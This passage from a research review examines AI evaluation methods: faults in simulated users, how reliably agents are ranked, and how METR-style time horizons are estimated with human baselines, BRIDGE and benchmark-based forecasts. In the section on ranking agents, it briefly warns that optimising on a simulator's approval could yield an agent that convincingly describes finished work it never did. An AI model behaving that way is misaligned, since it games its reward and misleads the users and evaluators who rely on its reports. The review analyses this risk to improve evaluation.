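| Forgets the requirements | Missed | Missed | Detected |
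| Writes in a different style | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Switches language | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Helps the agent debug its work | Detected | Detected | Detected |

The three sets of measures detected six, five and six faults. These counts are generous, because a fault counts as detected if the score on any one measure falls. SimulatorArena's measures detected simulated users' approval of broken work through a change in writing style, but the same users scored better on other measures.

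When the researchers combined each set's measures into one score, all three combined scores favoured users that approved broken work. Groups of sessions made up entirely of such users almost always scored higher than the normal group, probably because these users seldom complain. SWE-Together's measures count corrections and frustration against the simulator, so a user who accepts everything scores well. In the SimulatorArena set, the LLM judge rated the assistant about one point higher when the user approved broken work.

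The problem comes partly from the adaptation. The original *SimulatorArena* compares the judge's ratings with people's ratings and doesn't treat a higher rating as a sign of a better simulator. But a team that filters simulated sessions by a combined score could easily make that mistake and keep the sessions in which nobody noticed the errors.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults. The measures cover agreement with a reference ranking of agents, similarity to real users as a population, and fidelity to the original person in each session. The perfect result partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers grouped the ten faults by these same three levels. Faults chosen by an independent team would be a harder test.

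Their measures of population behaviour also failed, sometimes scoring faulty groups of simulated users above normal ones. The normal simulated users held longer conversations than real people, so stopping them too early brought the average length closer to the real one and raised the similarity score. The score for the mix of user actions, such as reporting a bug or asking for a change, had a similar problem. It perfectly separated normal groups from groups in which every user approved broken work, but when only 10% to 50% of users did so, the faulty groups usually scored higher. The normal simulator had probably been asking for too many corrections, so some undemanding users made the average more realistic.

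Detecting a fault from the average over many sessions is also much easier than identifying the faulty sessions. With the best of the new measures, a threshold strict enough to let through only 5% of faulty sessions kept only 10% of normal simulated ones. A team therefore can't repair a bad simulated test by discarding low-scoring sessions. Reading transcripts doesn't help much either. Two people who tried to pick the faulty session from each pair were right 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and only 68% of the time when the user had switched language.

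The method works for other proxies too. Before trusting an LLM judge, a team could delete the safety warning from some good medical answers, or change a drug dose, and check that the judge's scores fall. The drop should be large compared with the score differences between the models the team wants to rank. This test needs no new expert ratings, and a failure reveals a weakness in the judge, but a judge that passes may still miss faults the team didn't test.

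### Why agreement on rankings is not enough

The same study compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. All scores run from 0 to 100. The ranking score combines the order of nine agents with the gaps between them.

| Simulator | Agent ranking | Population behaviour | Single sessions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
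| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

SimulatorArena's simulator ranked agents most accurately, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67, but it led on neither measure of faithfulness to real users. The profile-based simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 had the most realistic population behaviour and came within a point of the best score on single sessions, yet its tau was only 0.44. Nine agents form 36 pairs, of which SimulatorArena's simulator ordered 30 correctly and the profile-based one 26. A difference of four pairs is too small to show that SimulatorArena's simulator would also rank other agents better.

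The reference ranking is questionable. It comes from about 1,000 real sessions per agent, but the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the users' reactions in both the real and the simulated sessions. If it misclassifies sarcasm as approval, it will do so in both, and the rankings may agree because of that shared error. The satisfaction score also counts the end of a session as a positive reaction, so a person who gives up after the agent's first reply is scored as fully satisfied.

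Even with a perfect reference, a high rank correlation can hide a serious error about one agent. Suppose a simulator ranks nine agents correctly except that it puts the fifth-best first. Only four of the 36 pairs are in the wrong order, so tau is 0.78, higher than any of the six simulators achieved. A company that used this ranking to choose the best agent would still buy the fifth-best.

A simulated user can also rank current agents correctly for reasons that won't hold for later ones. In one session, a real user had asked for a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. In the simulated version, one agent delivered the logo and banner as image files, while another delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results perfect. Such a simulator may still rank today's agents correctly if the better ones also write better code and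 make fewer mistakes. But it would overrate a new agent that convincingly describes finished work without doing it, and training an agent on the simulator's approval could produce this behavior.

Faithful behaviour isn't sufficient either. When the simulated user favoured one agent, the mix of user actions became more like that of real people, so the population score rose, and only the ranking measure detected the fault. The ranking measure was reliable when the bias affected all of that agent's sessions, but hardly better than chance when it affected a tenth of them. A simulator needs both kinds of evidence because they cover different faults.

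### How many real trials a check needs

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The human check needs at least two agents. In their study and in *Lost in Simulation*, people interacted with only one agent, so neither study could test whether simulators rank agents correctly.

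Such a check can still be expensive. Agents A and B from the earlier example have true success rates of 60% and 66%. Measuring the difference with a standard error of 2 points takes about 1,160 independent human conversations per agent. At $6 each, that is about $14,000 for both agents. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the number of conversations needed, because some of the variation in task difficulty cancels out.

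The simulated conversations can't replace many of the human ones in such an estimate. In *SimulatorArena*, the correlation for single tutoring conversations was 0.36. With that correlation, prediction-powered inference would reduce the number of human conversations needed by at most 13%. The simulator is far more useful for choosing which agents to test with humans.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues took the name "Sim2Real gap" from robotics, where researchers have studied the same problem for years. A robot simulator replaces the physical world instead of a person. It may get friction or an object's weight slightly wrong, or produce camera images that are too clean. If a robot's control program, called a policy, relies on such a detail, it can succeed in simulation but drop the object in reality.

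Physical trials are slow, so each policy may get only a few, which makes the measured success rates noisy. Suppose the policies' true success rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each policy makes 20 physical attempts. Chance adds an error of about 11 points to each measured rate, so the reliability is 225/(225 + 125), or 0.64. Even a simulator that predicted every true rate exactly would have an expected correlation of only about 0.80 with the measured rates. With 100 attempts per policy, that correlation rises to 0.95. To interpret a correlation between simulated and physical success, a reader needs to know the number of attempts per policy as well as the number of policies.

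## Estimating human baselines without new human runs

Human baselines, like robot trials, are noisy because each task gets only a few attempts. METR's time horizons depend on these timed human attempts. Researchers have tried three cheaper substitutes: inferring how long a task takes humans from how models perform on it, asking a language model to estimate that time, and predicting a new model's horizon from its scores on other benchmarks.

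### From timed attempts to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the published version of METR's original study:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt each task while a clock runs.
2. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If two people succeed, in 1 hour and 4 hours, the human time is 2 hours.
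3. Each AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. A logistic curve describes how the agent's chance of success falls as human time rises.

The curve is:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as t increases. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 15 minutes in this example. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

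A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

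Long tasks account for most of the cost. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at tasks from the two longer-task suites and succeeded in 286, so nearly half the attempts gave no usable completion time. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, so the typical four attempts at one of them would take up to 120 hours of skilled work, or $12,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

A human baseline also depends on who does the tasks. On a small set of issues in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the maintainers' times. Anyone estimating human time without new runs has to decide which group's time to estimate.

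### The estimates already in METR's data

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite, or about 66, use an expert's estimate instead of a measured human time, for example because too few people succeeded. In the original study, the researchers estimated the times for 21 of 169 tasks, or 12%. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that long tasks are more likely to have estimated times. The horizons of the strongest models therefore depend most on these estimates, which are the least certain part of the data.

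*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time of the best models' horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

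The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too. A rise from 1 hour to 2 hours and a rise from 2.3 hours to 4.6 are both one doubling. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. If the times for short tasks are right but the estimates for long tasks are double the true values, a real rise from 1 hour to 8 hours looks like a rise from 1 hour to 16, which is four doublings instead of three. ErnestScribbler couldn't test the related possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data.

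### Inferring human time from how models perform

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, infer human times from the results of AI models. They use item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same table of right and wrong answers. In their version, the chance that a model succeeds on a task is:

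P(success) = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

The difficulty scale has no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues converted it to minutes by fitting a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's 170 original tasks. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26, so a task three units harder than a 10-minute task should take people about 115 minutes. The line gives an estimated human time for any task that enough models have attempted.

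The line fits METR's tasks with an R² of 0.81. For a separate test, Liu and colleagues used Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition challenges with records of how long it took for someone to first solve each one. R² was only 0.45 there, but 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded time.

Range restriction can explain the lower R² on Cybench, since METR's tasks span a wider range of human times, from 1 second to 30 hours. If METR's human times typically differ from their average by a factor of 20, an R² of 0.81 leaves a typical error of a factor of nearly 4. On Cybench, a hit rate of 92.3% would correspond to a typical error of a factor of about 1.5, if the estimates are right on average and their errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

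On the same assumptions, however, the Cybench times would typically differ from their average by a factor of only about 1.7, so guessing that average for every challenge would put about 81% of the estimates within a factor of two. The real times are probably less regular, but BRIDGE's 92.3% is much less impressive if a constant guess does nearly as well. Liu and colleagues compared BRIDGE with a simpler formula based on success rates and with two language models, but not with a constant guess.

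METR's tasks also share few models with the other benchmarks. Item response theory can place two sets of tasks on one scale only through models that attempted both, or through a chain of such models. Of the models with results on METR's tasks, six also had results on SWE-bench Verified, but only one, an early version of GPT-4o, had results on Cybench. None had results on GDPval or MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, although BRIDGE estimates human times for both. Randomly removing half of the results barely changed the order of difficulty (a Spearman correlation above 0.97), which shows that the estimates are stable but doesn't test whether they match human times.

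A more basic problem arises when models are unusually weak at work that people find easy. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Suppose a visual task takes people 3 minutes, but models fail on it as often as on software tasks that take people 2 hours. BRIDGE would estimate that the visual task takes people 2 hours. It would then assign a two-hour horizon to a model that can barely do the task, and its results would not show the weakness that timing people would have revealed.

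BRIDGE also can't measure the difficulty of a task that no model has solved. If every model fails, the results show that the task is too hard for all of them, but not by how much. Liu and colleagues therefore left out Cybench challenges that no model solved. An evaluator preparing for stronger models would most want to measure these tasks.

BRIDGE reproduces the trend in METR's time horizons better than the horizons themselves. It estimated that horizons doubled about every six months, close to the seven months in Kwa and colleagues' study. But it estimated a horizon of roughly two hours for the best model it evaluated, Claude Opus 4.5, while METR had measured about five. The agreement on the trend is only partly independent validation, because BRIDGE uses METR's human times to set the scale that converts difficulty into minutes, although Liu and colleagues describe the validation as independent.

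### Asking a language model for the time

Asking a language model how long a task would take is even cheaper, because no model has to attempt the task. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 a description of each task and some examples of easier and harder ones, and asked for a single estimate in minutes. On Cybench, both models put the challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, where human annotators had sorted tasks into four time ranges from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours, both models' estimates were too close together to separate the longer tasks. BRIDGE did better on both benchmarks.

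Timing people on a few tasks can correct a consistent overestimate, much as gold labels correct a judge's bias. If the errors of individual estimates typically differ from the average error by a factor of 2, timing ten randomly chosen tasks would measure the correction to within about 25%. But estimates for tasks too long for people to attempt would still depend on extrapolation.

Estimates that are too close together cause more trouble, as this invented example shows.

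| Task | Human time | Language model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| B | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| C | 4 hours | 2 hours |

The estimates rank the tasks correctly, and the logarithms of the two times correlate perfectly. But if AI agents advance from tasks like A to tasks like C, their horizon has doubled four times while the estimates show only two doublings, so progress would appear half as fast as it is. Someone with a few measured times could stretch the estimates back to the right scale, but stretching them also magnifies their random errors. In this example, an estimate that was off by a factor of 1.5 would be off by a factor of 2.25 after the correction.

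The estimate also depends on whose time the prompt asks for. For SWE-bench, Liu and colleagues asked how long an engineer moderately familiar with the code would take, whereas the contractors METR timed usually had little or no familiarity with the code. In METR's comparison, contractors took at least five times as long as maintainers, so a language model's estimate could be accurate for one group and badly wrong for the other.

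### Where difficulty hardly rises with human time

METR's curve and BRIDGE's line both assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's version of the curve can be written as:

log[P/(1 − P)] = α − β × log₂(t)

α is the model's ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with f(log₂ t), where f is a flexible curve that never falls and is the same for every model. If the assumption were right, f would be a straight line. It is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI models, a task that takes people half an hour is hardly more difficult, on average, than one that takes them 2 minutes.

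This makes comparisons of horizons within that stretch misleading. Suppose that increasing human time from 2 to 30 minutes lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.2, with an equal drop for each doubling. Model A has a horizon of 3.9 minutes. Model B's log-odds are 0.1 higher on every task, so its horizon is 15.2 minutes, almost four times as long. Yet on tasks where A succeeds 50% of the time, B succeeds only 52.5% of the time. In the earlier example with β equal to 1, a model with a horizon four times as long as A's would succeed on such tasks 80% of the time.

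Small measurement errors are magnified in the same way. If A's success rate came out 2.5 points too high because a few tasks happened to suit it, its horizon would appear to be about 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that the flexible curve substantially changed the estimated horizons of six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

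The same proportional increase in the horizon therefore doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch mainly affects GPT-4-era models, and the old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models.

This is hard to detect from an overall measure of fit. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of the models' abilities to match METR's horizons, R² was 0.996. They suggest that METR's figures may therefore be closer to a measure of general ability on these tasks than to a true time horizon. The figures would still rank models well, but a reader couldn't take the number of minutes literally in the flat stretch.

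The same stretch limits BRIDGE, which estimates human completion times from model results. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are equally difficult for models, model results can't be used to distinguish them. A method that assigned every task in this range the geometric mean, about 8 minutes, would be wrong by a factor of nearly 4 at either end, and the R² of 0.81 over a range from seconds to 30 hours would barely reflect that error.

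Outside software, human time may predict AI success too weakly for a time horizon to mean much. Nguyen and Fithian cite work in which human time hardly predicted AI success on video understanding or on a broad range of economic tasks. METR's note on limits describes a similar case within software, from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should roughly follow the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate.

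### Predicting a horizon from other benchmarks

A forecaster can also predict a new model's horizon from its scores on other benchmarks, without running METR's tasks. Forecasters usually start with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks and combines the results into one ability score per model. This score isn't measured in human time, so the forecaster must fit a line relating it to the horizons METR has already measured.

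A February 2026 forecast of this kind tried to predict METR's results for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the index and estimated the models' abilities from ten benchmarks in all. To relate ability to the logarithm of the horizon, the forecaster fitted a line to eight models released in 2025, giving more weight to the stronger ones. The line fitted recent models closely, but eight points leave a wide margin of error, and both new models were likely to lie beyond most of those points.

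The ability estimates were even less reliable. GPT-5.3-Codex had usable scores on three benchmarks and Opus 4.6 on four, and they shared only one, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex led 65% to 63%. But Opus scored extremely high on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which the fit estimated to be the hardest benchmark, so the forecast put Opus far ahead.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark scores. Adding them lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-bench Pro. In the new forecast, Codex was slightly ahead of Opus, although the two models and their scores had not changed.

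This can happen because, in the item response formula, a model's estimated ability depends on the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks it took. With a discrimination of 1, a score of 70% on a benchmark of difficulty 3 implies an ability of 3.85. If another model's results lower the estimated difficulty to 2, the same score implies an ability of 2.85. When two models have few benchmarks in common, such revisions affect them differently and can reverse their order. The high correlation between ability and horizon across the eight older models does not reveal this problem, because those models had more complete sets of scores.

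Companies also choose which scores to publish. If each company reports the benchmarks on which its model does best, the forecast will be too high for both models, especially the one whose company was more selective. The forecaster suspected this and privately expected lower values than the first fit gave, about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but according to Cotra the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so 8.7 hours was also compatible with the data. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on this result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." One such measurement can't show whether the forecast's method works. It also wouldn't be reliable for close comparisons, since METR's note on limits advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

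*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google published about research work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies' figures cover different and messier work, and Kwa and colleagues had found that models do worse on messy tasks than on clean tasks of the same length, so the gap doesn't show that the ECI predicts METR's results badly. But a company that used the ECI to plan how much of its own research AI could take over would make a very large error, even if the ECI predicted METR's horizons perfectly.

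### When tasks outgrow human runs

To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its success rate would fall to 50% only on tasks longer than those in the data, so METR has to extrapolate the curve. This is why the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval was so high. Tokenfeed reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added that model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

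A lower limit can still be enough for some decisions. If a company has promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 4 hours, an interval that starts at 8.5 hours would trigger them. But a lower limit can't show whether the next model is twice as good.

Longer tasks would restore the precision, but timing people on them soon becomes impractical. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours. Four attempts at each of 20 month-long tasks would take 13,360 hours, over five times the total human time in the original study, even if nobody failed. The people would also need to work without AI help, and the models would keep improving in the meantime.

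New tasks can change the trend as well as extend it. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) attributes this to new tasks that probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours. If the human times in that range are only estimates, an error in them would be indistinguishable from a real change in the relationship.

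METR now accepts estimates of how long people would take on the longest tasks. Its latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

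The update also adds open-ended tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Comparing models directly with people this way doesn't require knowing how long a task takes, but experts must judge the work, so human evaluation remains the main expense.
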